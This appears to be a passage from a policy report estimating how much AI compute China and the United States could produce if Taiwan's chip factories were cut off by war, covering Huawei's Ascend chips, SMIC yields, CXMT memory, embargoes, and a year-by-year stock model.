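Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The result matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. The compute figures in the table use a rating of about half an H100-equivalent for each Ascend 950 and 0.76 for each 910C.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
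|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably from China's CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to roughly the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI reports. About 370,000 of them need foreign memory, so Huawei could make around 500,000 a year using only Chinese memory, mostly in chips without HBM.

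Huawei has adapted with the 950PR, which has the same processor dies as the 950DT but memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so slow memory matters less than when the model generates its answer.

The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei is shipping its own HBM, but nobody has named the factory that makes it. Since Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter, some of those 240,000 chips will probably arrive in 2027.

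### Why the 1% figure does not apply after a cut-off

Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though China's memory production is growing fast. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times. But Nvidia's newer processors should then get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so

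2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Both of Nvidia's advantages in this calculation depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Without those factories, Nvidia's 2028 output would be far below the roughly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects.

Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around 1 million in 2028. Epoch AI's assumptions about memory production imply roughly 400,000 for 2027. The middle estimate for American supply is 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year after a cut-off and 5.8 million in the third. Huawei's output in 2028 would be a substantial fraction of what American buyers could add that year, without counting its chips with ordinary memory or other Chinese companies' chips.

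Huawei's chips also compare better on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would together have as much memory bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s.

### SMIC's processors

SMIC could probably make several times as many AI processors as China has HBM for. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of those wafers in their main forecast.

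Yield is the weak point. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−DA).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors come out working. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula gives 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 and 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C.

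Huawei's newest chip probably has a lower rating than the one it replaced because using smaller dies gives Huawei more than twice as much compute from each wafer. About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer and 50 would work, enough for 25 chips, or 12.6 H100-equivalents. A wafer of the larger dies would yield about 14 good ones, enough for seven 910Cs, or a little over 5 H100-equivalents.

At the 35% yield, a line running 1,000 wafers a month would supply dies for

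1,000 × 12 × 50 ÷ 2 × 0.505 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents a year.

The same number of wafers at TSMC's Arizona factory could supply about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Still, 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, a third of the company's advanced capacity, would be enough for 3 million, or about 2.4 million if a fifth of the packages failed. That is nearly three times what Huawei should make in 2026.

A cut-off would also put new demands on SMIC. Xiaomi and Oppo have had phone processors made at TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used TSMC for its data-centre processors and for the switches that link its AI chips. Any of these orders that could move would go to SMIC. Losing the phone chips would be easier to accept than losing the switches, which Huawei's large AI systems need to work.

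Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues mention reports that these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but they also expected high-volume production to remain at SMIC for the time being, and equipment spending is weak evidence that a factory can produce working chips.

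Better manufacturing processes won't add much to the AI compute China can produce before 2030. Epoch AI expects export controls to keep SMIC in the 5- to 7-nanometre class for the rest of the decade. China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready before then.

### CXMT's memory

CXMT is China's largest memory maker, and its HBM production will largely determine how many good AI chips China can make. The SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses put CXMT's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer started in August doesn't become part of a finished Huawei Ascend chip until January, so each year's chips depend mostly on the smaller capacity of the year before. Adjusting for this timing cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

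Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's similar estimate of 240,000 chips also relies on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT's factories, so the two estimates aren't independent. Downing's report suggests that this view might be too optimistic, in which case both estimates are too high.

CXMT has plenty of room to expand HBM production. HBM takes up less than a tenth of its memory wafers in 2026, and Patel and colleagues calculate that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its capacity. Twenty million stacks would be enough for about 4 million Ascend 950DTs, or 2 million H100-equivalents. During a war, Beijing could order CXMT to put HBM ahead of memory for phones and PCs, but before converting ordinary lines the company would have to obtain and install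 equipment for drilling vertical connections through the dies and stacking them.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if all Chinese memory makers together reached 2 million wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month, which would proportionally reduce the range to about 8 to 13 million.

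With that much memory, SMIC's wafer capacity might become the limit. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take 100,000 to 150,000 SMIC wafers a month, assuming the compute per wafer calculated above and a fifth of the packages failing. SMIC's entire advanced capacity should be only 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. A yield of 60% would cut the 150,000 to about 87,000, and a denser process would reduce it a little more. The top of Epoch AI's range is possible, but only if both SMIC and the memory makers succeed.

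China can get around a shortage of HBM by making more chips like Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues dismissed this option in 2025 because slower memory is a poor fit for leading language models, but Huawei has since planned half of its 2026 production around such chips. Its published plans through 2029 return to faster memory, though it could presumably make chips like the 950PR again if HBM ran short.

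### Packaging

Packaging is a relative strength for China. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and JCET and Tongfu are now building capacity to stack HBM for CXMT. China would still have an equivalent of CoWoS after a cut-off.

Packaging will get harder. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. One bad connection can ruin the whole package, including all the memory on it. Epoch AI's projections to 2028 assume that HBM remains the scarcest part, so they would be too high if packaging limited production more than HBM did.

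Huawei's longer-term plan is to bond one processor die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030. Stacking raises the compute in each package but doesn't produce more working dies, and it can waste working dies by pairing them with faulty ones. If a company bonds untested dies and 70% are good, about half of the pairs will work. If only 12% are good, one pair in seventy will work.

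### Machines and spare parts

Almost everything above depends on imported machines, and Chinese companies have bought a great many of them. The US has pressed Japan and the Netherlands to match its export controls, but they have often done so months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers have used the delays to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled equipment in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it. ASML can still sell some Chinese factories an older scanner, the NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre chips if cost and speed don't matter much.

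Packaging equipment has been even easier for China to buy. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that bond one die directly to another. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. The export controls don't cover these machines or most of the other tools needed to bond two layers.

A stockpile of machines protects expansion plans better than daily production, because installed machines need replacement parts and many also need their makers' engineers and software. Patel and colleagues describe large stocks of machines but not of spare parts. China's own toolmakers are improving. Huawei created one, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, and another, Naura, showed a bonding machine in March 2026. If US allies stopped supplying all parts and service during a war, SMIC's output might hold up for some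 months, but it is hard to predict after that.

### How other estimates compare

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the best-known alternative forecast in December 2025. His paper, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives a median case based on the high end of public estimates and an aggressive case with twice as many chips.

| Estimate of Huawei's output, in chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
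|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues, with no more foreign HBM in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

McGuire's "aggressive" figure for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of what Huawei made. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2026 was far too low, mainly because they left out chips with ordinary memory.

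McGuire's 2027 cases come to about 1 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. McGuire doesn't base them on memory supply, so the larger one is little evidence that China could get enough memory for 4 million chips. To make that many, China would need many more 950PRs or much more HBM than Epoch AI expects.

Huawei now plans to launch its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it first intended, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. An earlier launch adds little compute while memory is scarce, unless the new chip delivers more compute per gigabyte of memory.

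### Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei

Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production to Huawei. That share would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon is the strongest of the other Chinese AI chip designers, which also include Baidu, Alibaba, Biren and MetaX. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of chips for Chinese AI servers.

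These companies add less to China's total compute than their product lists suggest, because they compete with Huawei for the same SMIC wafers and CXMT memory. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. An HBM stack that goes to Cambricon instead of Huawei leaves China's total compute roughly unchanged.

Market shares can also mislead about how many chips China can make. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an analysts' forecast that would be good news for Cambricon and Huawei, but Chinese companies could reach 90% without making more chips if Nvidia's sales collapsed.

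### What China would lose

The largest possible loss is legal imports of Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for this chip and began judging each application (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a seller's shipments to China to half of what it ships to American customers of the same product. That limit would tighten automatically as American buyers moved to newer chips.

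McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is rated for the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so these would equal about 3 million H100s, more than China's total stock at the end of 2025 by the median estimate. It is unclear how many H200s have reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster, while Beijing had been discouraging companies from buying. A cut-off would end the trade regardless, because TSMC makes the H200 too.

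Smuggled Nvidia chips would run out for the same reason. Smuggled memory might still be available, since most HBM comes from South Korea. Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Smaller amounts could still matter in the first year, when Chinese HBM is scarcest.

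China would also lose the chips made in Taiwan for Chinese designers, though the US government has already blocked many of them. In June 2026 two US senators asked the Trump administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The Chinese government was considering its own ban on using foreign foundries, but the US government acted first with the November rules. Those rules also apply to companies that package chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

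Reported details suggest the rules are strict. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, found no mainland Chinese company on the US government's list of approved chip designers. TSMC is also checking its customers' parent companies, shareholders and shipping routes. Samsung has stopped some shipments too, though the size of the halt is unconfirmed. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean account of Financial Times reporting.

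The same rules also cover chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. If the rules work, Chinese companies will have less foreign compute to lose by the time of any cut-off.

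A US rule would extend export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, which could affect Huawei's network of related chip factories. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table shows how much AI compute, in H100-equivalents, all Chinese companies together could add each year after a cut-off at the start of 2027. The first, third and fifth years match those in the American estimates.

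| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 5.4 million |
| **Middle** | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 12 million |
| **High** | 2 million | 4.2 million | 8.7 million | 18 million | 27 million |

The middle case uses Epoch AI's projection for Chinese HBM to 2028 and adds the memory that goes to Huawei's competitors. It then assumes that CXMT reaches ten times its 2026 HBM capacity by the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers reasonable, and that CXMT's customers get somewhat more compute from each gigabyte. Chips with ordinary memory add half a million H100-equivalents a year. Output in 2027 is no higher than in 2026 because foreign memory is no longer available.

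The low case assumes that HBM production runs a year late and that SMIC has fewer wafers to spare for chips with ordinary memory. The high case starts from McGuire's aggressive figure for 2027 and reaches the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, which this report uses as the total for the whole country because SMIC might not be able to support more. The 2031 figures are the least certain and are simply the 2030 figures plus 50%.

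All three cases assume that Chinese factories survive undamaged and can still get foreign parts and materials. An embargo could push output below the low case.

In the middle cases, American buyers would add 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year, compared with China's 1 million, and 14 million in the fifth year, compared with China's 12 million. The ranges overlap so much that either country could add more.

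## What else a war over Taiwan would break

The estimates of American and Chinese production assume that only Taiwan's factories are lost. South Korea still ships memory, Japan still ships chemicals, and Chinese factories still get foreign parts. That could be nearly right after an earthquake or a short blockade. In a war, some of these supplies would probably fail too, and the United States and China depend on different ones.

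### South Korea's memory

Losing South Korea would hurt the United States far more than China. In the middle estimate, American buyers would add 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year, of which about 1.2 million need HBM. The other 0.4 million need ordinary graphics memory, which Micron would also have to supply if Samsung and SK Hynix couldn't. The estimate of 1 million for China already assumes no foreign memory. So without South Korea, China could add more than twice as much compute as the United States in the first year.

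A fairly small stockpile of HBM would prevent this at first, because American buyers would need about as much in the first year as Nvidia uses in a month in 2026. But much of Nvidia's supply could be stuck at TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan. By the third year, American buyers would need about 19 million stacks a year, and Micron would probably have to build new factories to supply them.

South Korean chip factories could stop even if nobody attacked them. In ChinaTalk's interview *The Chemistry of Chips*, Carl Jackson, who has worked in the specialty gas industry for more than 25 years, says a chip factory needs about 60 different gases and can't run if any one of them is missing. South Korea and Taiwan import almost all their chemicals, and factories keep very little in reserve, partly because permits limit how much of the dangerous ones they can store. For hydrofluoric acid, the limit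 is about a month's supply. Ships carrying these chemicals to South Korea might have to pass close to the fighting, and some of the chemicals come from China.

### Why total chip capacity is a poor guide

Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, has suggested that China might prefer destroying TSMC to capturing it. He puts Taiwan's share of world chip capacity at 22%, South Korea's at 28% and China's at 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. He argues that if Taiwan and South Korea both stopped producing chips, China's share would jump to about a third and keep growing.

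On his own figures, the jump would be smaller. Half of the world's capacity would remain, and China's 12 points out of that 50 would give it a 24% share. To reach a third, China would have to expand its capacity by more than half, or other countries would have to lose another 14% of the world's original capacity.

Neither 24% nor a third is much of a guide to AI chip production. In capacity figures, a wafer of simple chips for washing machines counts the same as a wafer of Blackwells. AI chips need so few wafers that a country could have a large share of the world's capacity and make no AI chips. Most of China's capacity is for older kinds of chips, and SMIC can't use it to make AI processors without different machines.

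Measuring chip sales by where companies are based gives nearly the opposite result. The American chip industry's trade association reports that companies based in the United States made 50.4% of the world's chip sales in 2024, and Chinese companies 4.5% (SIA 2025). Without Taiwanese and South Korean companies, the American share would rise to about 70% and the Chinese share to 6%. This measure is also misleading, because it includes Nvidia's sales of chips that Nvidia can't make without TSMC.

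Aasholm could still be right that China would gain if supply from both countries were cut off, but the reason would be American AI chips' need for South Korean memory, much more than total wafer capacity.

### Japan's chemicals and machines

Japan supplies blank wafers, light-sensitive chemicals called photoresists, and some of the machines that print chips. Which side a disruption would favour depends on its cause. If Japan stopped selling to China, only China would lose these supplies, but if China blockaded Japan, American and South Korean factories would lose them too. Japan would presumably have stopped selling to China by then, so a blockade would do little further harm to China's chipmakers.

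*Taiwan* (Collins, Erickson and Pottinger, 2024) quotes a Chinese air force textbook which claims that once China holds Taiwan, blockades could "basically" destroy Japan's economy and its ability to make war. A textbook is weak evidence of what the Chinese navy and air force could do against Japan and the United States together. Japan also makes many of its own gases, so its chemical plants and chip factories would be harder to stop than Taiwan's.

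China's export controls on tungsten have already put pressure on Japan's chemical makers in peacetime. These companies need tungsten to make tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit metal inside chips, and Japan has almost no tungsten of its own. The newsletter Global Semi Research claims that the controls cut off the Japanese producers' supply overnight. However, *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) reported in July that the gas was still available, although tungsten prices had jumped and chipmakers need 18 to 24 months to approve a new supplier. The newsletter probably exaggerates the immediate damage, but a wartime ban would be harder to get around than export licences.

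### An embargo on Chinese factories

Isaacs (2025) testified to the US Senate Finance Committee that American companies have almost half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and companies in allied countries have nearly all the rest. In a war, the US and its allies could stop selling China machines, parts and repairs all at once.

China is becoming less vulnerable to this. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese companies made about 35% of the tools installed at chip factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. But Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, finds that while Chinese toolmakers gained market share in machines that add, remove and clean layers of material, the machines that print the patterns remained among their weakest products. Chinese toolmakers also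 lost share in every major category of packaging and testing tools. This is a problem for China's HBM production, because CXMT needs such tools to stack memory dies.

An embargo would therefore hurt China mainly by slowing expansion. In the middle estimate, Chinese companies add 27 million H100-equivalents from 2027 to 2031. If an embargo held production at the 2027 level, the total would be only 5 million. That figure is probably too low, given China's stockpile of machines, but it could be too high if factories ran out of spare parts. Even half of that 22 million reduction would be a big gain for the United States.

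Cutting off chemicals would be less effective. Jackson says China can now make almost all the gases that chip factories use, in nearly large enough quantities to supply the whole world. Helium, which factories use for cooling, is the main exception. China has to import it, and it is hard to stockpile because the special containers cost about $1 million each and start to lose helium after 45 days. The United States produces a lot of helium, but an embargo would work only if other exporters joined it. Photoresists are probably a bigger problem for China, because so many come from Japan.

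The embargo would also have to hold. If China had bombed Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would have much stronger reasons to cooperate than in peacetime, but perhaps not if China had only started inspecting ships.

### What China could withhold

American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) cites an October 2026 SIA report that found 95% of it comes from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68% is made there. So at least $7 billion of the goods bought from these apparently safe suppliers is made elsewhere. Ruberry puts China's own share at just over 5%, or about $1.4 billion.

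A five per cent share by dollar value is a poor guide to what a factory can do without. Jackson gives the example of a gas that costs a factory only $100,000 a year but can stop production if it runs out. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), which Jackson wrote with the historian Chris Miller, puts the whole specialty gas and chemical business at about $5 billion and the chip industry it supports at $1 trillion.

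China has a lot of power over some of these markets, including the one for nitrogen trifluoride, which every chip factory uses for cleaning. Jackson says Taiwan depends entirely on China for the gas, and thinks Taiwan's chip factories would shut down if China restricted exports. A single Chinese producer makes 55,000 tonnes a year, about seven times what all of China needs.

Chipmakers have coped with sudden shortages before. Ukraine supplied about 70% of the world's neon before the Russian invasion in 2022, and 90% of the highly purified neon that American chipmakers used, according to CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production*. Yet Miller says in the ChinaTalk interview that the loss hardly affected chip production. An explosion at a Japanese nitrogen trifluoride plant in 2024 also did little damage, because customers found other suppliers. Finding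 other suppliers would be harder if China stopped exporting, since China has most of the spare capacity.

Losing access to China's rare earths would cause a slower problem. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* (2026) reports that China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths and forecasts that most alternative projects will reach full scale only around 2035. Chip factories need rare earths mainly for the magnets in their machines' motors. In October, TSMC began asking suppliers for factory automation equipment without Chinese rare-earth magnets, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*. Machines already in use have their magnets, so a ban would mostly delay new factories, which the United States would need.

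The two embargoes would work at different speeds. American factories could run short of a Chinese gas within weeks and need up to two years to approve another supplier, unless they had approved one in advance. Chinese factories could probably run for some months without foreign parts, but China might need many years to replace the best foreign machines. China could therefore do better in the first year or two of such a trade war, and the United States would probably do better after that. AEI argues that reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage, though it doesn't think the United States can become self-sufficient.

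### Whether China could run captured factories

Collins and colleagues warn that if China captured Taiwan's chip factories in working order, it would control nearly all of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. A prominent Chinese economist said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that opposes a commitment to defend Taiwan, argued later that year that the factories would be useless to China because they need machines and materials from the United States and its allies, who would stop supplying them. It cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, mostly in the United States or allied countries. It also quotes a warning in a report to the US Congress that a sudden shutdown can damage machines so badly that repairs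 take months or years. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* also says China would be "incapable of operating Taiwan's fabs".

The argument about machines is still convincing. TSMC's best processes use ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which need regular servicing. ASML can also shut them off remotely, according to unnamed sources in a 2024 Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. Even Collins and colleagues, who fear that the factories could be captured, think they might struggle badly to recover.

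The argument about materials has weakened since 2022. China now makes most of the gases itself and supplies some of Taiwan's. China might also be able to restart older lines that don't use EUV scanners, including some that can make 7-nanometre chips like those TSMC once made for Huawei.

The factories could be useful to China even if they ran poorly. If China got just 5% of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity working and had enough good processors and memory, it could make about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly twice the middle estimate for all Chinese production in 2027. But those chips would need more than 6 million stacks of HBM, about three times what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. China's shortage of memory would limit what it gained from TSMC, at least early on. Micron's memory factories in Taiwan might be more useful, though they too depend on American machines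 and engineers.

Any finished chips that Chinese forces captured would be useful immediately. Nvidia is expected to produce an average of about 440,000 H100-equivalents a week in 2026. Capturing two or three weeks' worth from Taiwanese warehouses and server plants would give China as much compute as its own factories are expected to make in a year. Nvidia and its suppliers would try to fly the chips out first, but a long blockade before an invasion could leave them with no time or far too many chips to move.

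### The engineers

TSMC's engineers could be more valuable to China than its buildings. They have already solved the problems SMIC faces, so they might help it get more working dies from each wafer. This would add little compute while memory was China's main shortage, but it could matter a lot by 2030, when SMIC might run short of wafers. However, many engineers would refuse to cooperate, and others would leave.

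The United States also needs these people to support TSMC's Arizona factories. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers both evacuating essential staff and destroying or sabotaging the factories in Taiwan as ways to keep TSMC's abilities out of Chinese hands. An evacuation would also help the Arizona factories, where a few hundred of the right engineers might be enough to make a difference.

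Some Americans, including the former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, have proposed destroying the factories if China invades. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China would want Taiwan just as much without them. Destroying them also looks like a bad trade in terms of compute, because it would prevent China from restarting a small part of production but end any chance of American companies getting the rest back after a ceasefire.

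### A deal over Taiwan's chips

If the factories survived, China could gain more compute from negotiating than from trying to run them itself. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests the United States might loosen its export controls, or let China use technology from TSMC or ASML, as part of a settlement. China might be able to get this without a full war, by blockading Taiwan or seizing some outlying islands and then offering to stop.

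China bargained this way in 2025, when it cut exports of rare earths and other minerals and Washington had to negotiate to get them back. The White House said Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a Chinese promise to deal with the shortages. But the visit produced no concrete framework for export controls, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), so it is hard to know how much the United States would concede under greater pressure.

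A deal that restarted Taiwan's factories could help China a lot and still leave the United States further ahead. If production returned to its 2026 level and China could buy a tenth of Nvidia's chips, China would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year on top of the 1 million or so it made itself. But buyers elsewhere, most of them American, would get more than 20 million instead of the 1.6 million in the middle estimate for the first year. China would need about half of Nvidia's output to keep up. This assumes the United States could trust the arrangement, but if China controlled Taiwan's ports, it could change the shares at any time.

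If the war had destroyed the factories, the United States would have fewer chips to offer, and its most valuable concession might be to let China buy South Korean HBM. Since SMIC can make far more processors than China has memory for, extra memory could more than double China's output fairly quickly. Access to ASML's best scanners would be worth more in the long run, but China would need years to install them and develop a process that used them.

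### Attacks on factories and data centres

According to the LessWrong post, if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, they might attack each other's chip factories and data centres. If both countries' factories stopped, the AI compute already installed would matter much more, and the American stock should be about eleven times China's at the end of 2026.

Attacks on data centres could reduce that lead, but China would have to disable more than nine-tenths of American compute to eliminate it, even if its own data centres were untouched. Colossus 2, the largest site, has only about 5% of the American total. A cyberattack on the power grid could stop many sites at once, but the chips would probably survive and could run again when the power came back. Chips destroyed by a missile might be impossible to replace for years.

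## How the balance would change year by year

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asked for a model that compares the growth of American and Chinese chip production after a cut-off. A simple one needs three things for each country: the compute it starts with, the compute it adds each year, and the share of its chips that it loses each year. Then

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + the year's production.

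These results are this report's own calculations, not a published forecast. They start from the estimates above of 31 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2.7 million in China at the end of 2026. In the calculations, both countries lose 10% of their chips a year.

Suppose first that the United States can make no AI chips and China makes 1 million H100-equivalents every year. After one year the United States has 31 × 0.9 = 27.9 million, and China has 2.7 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.4 million. China moves ahead in year 13, when it has 8.1 million and the United States has 7.9 million. By then China has about a quarter of what the United States started with.

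If China's output instead doubles every year, China moves ahead in year 5, with 30 million against 18 million for the United States. The table shows the year China moves ahead at growth rates in between. It also shows the case where US output stays at 1.6 million a year, the middle estimate for the first year after a cut-off.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output, starting from 1 million | No American output | American output of 1.6 million every year |
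|---|---|---|
| None | Year 13 | Never |
| 25% | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| 50% | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| 100% | Year 5 | Year 5 |

If neither country's output grows, the one that makes more stays ahead permanently, however small both outputs are, because retirements limit how large each country's stock can get. If 10% of the stock is retired each year, a country that makes 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year levels off at 16 million, where it loses as many each year as it adds. A country that makes 1 million a year levels off at 10 million.

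The timing of the crossover depends much more on China's growth rate than on the starting ratio. If China's output doubled every year, a US starting total of 62 million instead of 31 million would delay the crossover by less than a year. If China's output grew by 25% a year instead of doubling, the crossover would come about three years later.

### Whether China's output could keep doubling

Doubling annually from 1 million H100-equivalents means making 16 million in the fifth year and 32 million in the sixth. Memory supply might allow the first few doublings. In the forecasts above, CXMT's high-bandwidth memory capacity grows about 1.8-fold a year, and Chinese designers could make up the shortfall by getting more compute from each gigabyte. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could build chips with less memory per processor. Those chips would need more processor wafers, though, so SMIC's capacity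 might become the limit sooner.

SMIC would probably become the limit anyway. At the yields assumed above, making 16 million in the fifth year would take about 133,000 wafers a month, and making 32 million in the sixth would take about 267,000, compared with a capacity of around 80,000 in 2027. Better yields might be enough for the fifth year, but the sixth would also need many more machines.

China would have to make most of those machines itself if the United States and its allies enforced an embargo. *A 2032 takeoff story*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, has Chinese toolmakers mass-producing scanners for 7-nanometre chips by 2027 and on course for extreme ultraviolet scanners around 2031. After talking to experts, its author now puts this pace nearer the 30th percentile than the middle of the range. Even at that pace, the extreme ultraviolet scanners would arrive too late to help with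 the first five years of output.

Three doublings, from 1 million to 8 million, therefore look possible if Chinese factories keep getting foreign parts, but five doublings by 2032 look very unlikely. The middle estimate for China is three doublings followed by a 50% rise.

### The middle estimates

The next table uses the middle estimates for both countries. The American figures for 2028 and 2030 use the same packaging assumptions as those for the other years.

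| End of year | US adds | US stock | China adds | China's stock | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 31 million | – | 2.7 million | 11.5 to 1 |
| 2027 | 1.6 million | 29.5 million | 1 million | 3.4 million | 8.6 to 1 |
| 2028 | 3.5 million | 30.1 million | 2 million | 5.1 million | 5.9 to 1 |
| 2029 | 5.8 million | 32.8 million | 4 million | 8.6 million | 3.8 to 1 |
| 2030 | 10 million | 39.6 million | 8 million | 15.7 million | 2.5 to 1 |
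| 2031 | 14 million | 49.6 million | 12 million | 26.1 million | 1.9 to 1 |

The American stock hardly changes for three years, because new chips do little more than replace the ones that fail. China's stock grows almost tenfold in five years, but the gap between the two shrinks only from 28 million to 23 million. The United States still adds slightly more than China every year, and it loses more only because its stock is larger.

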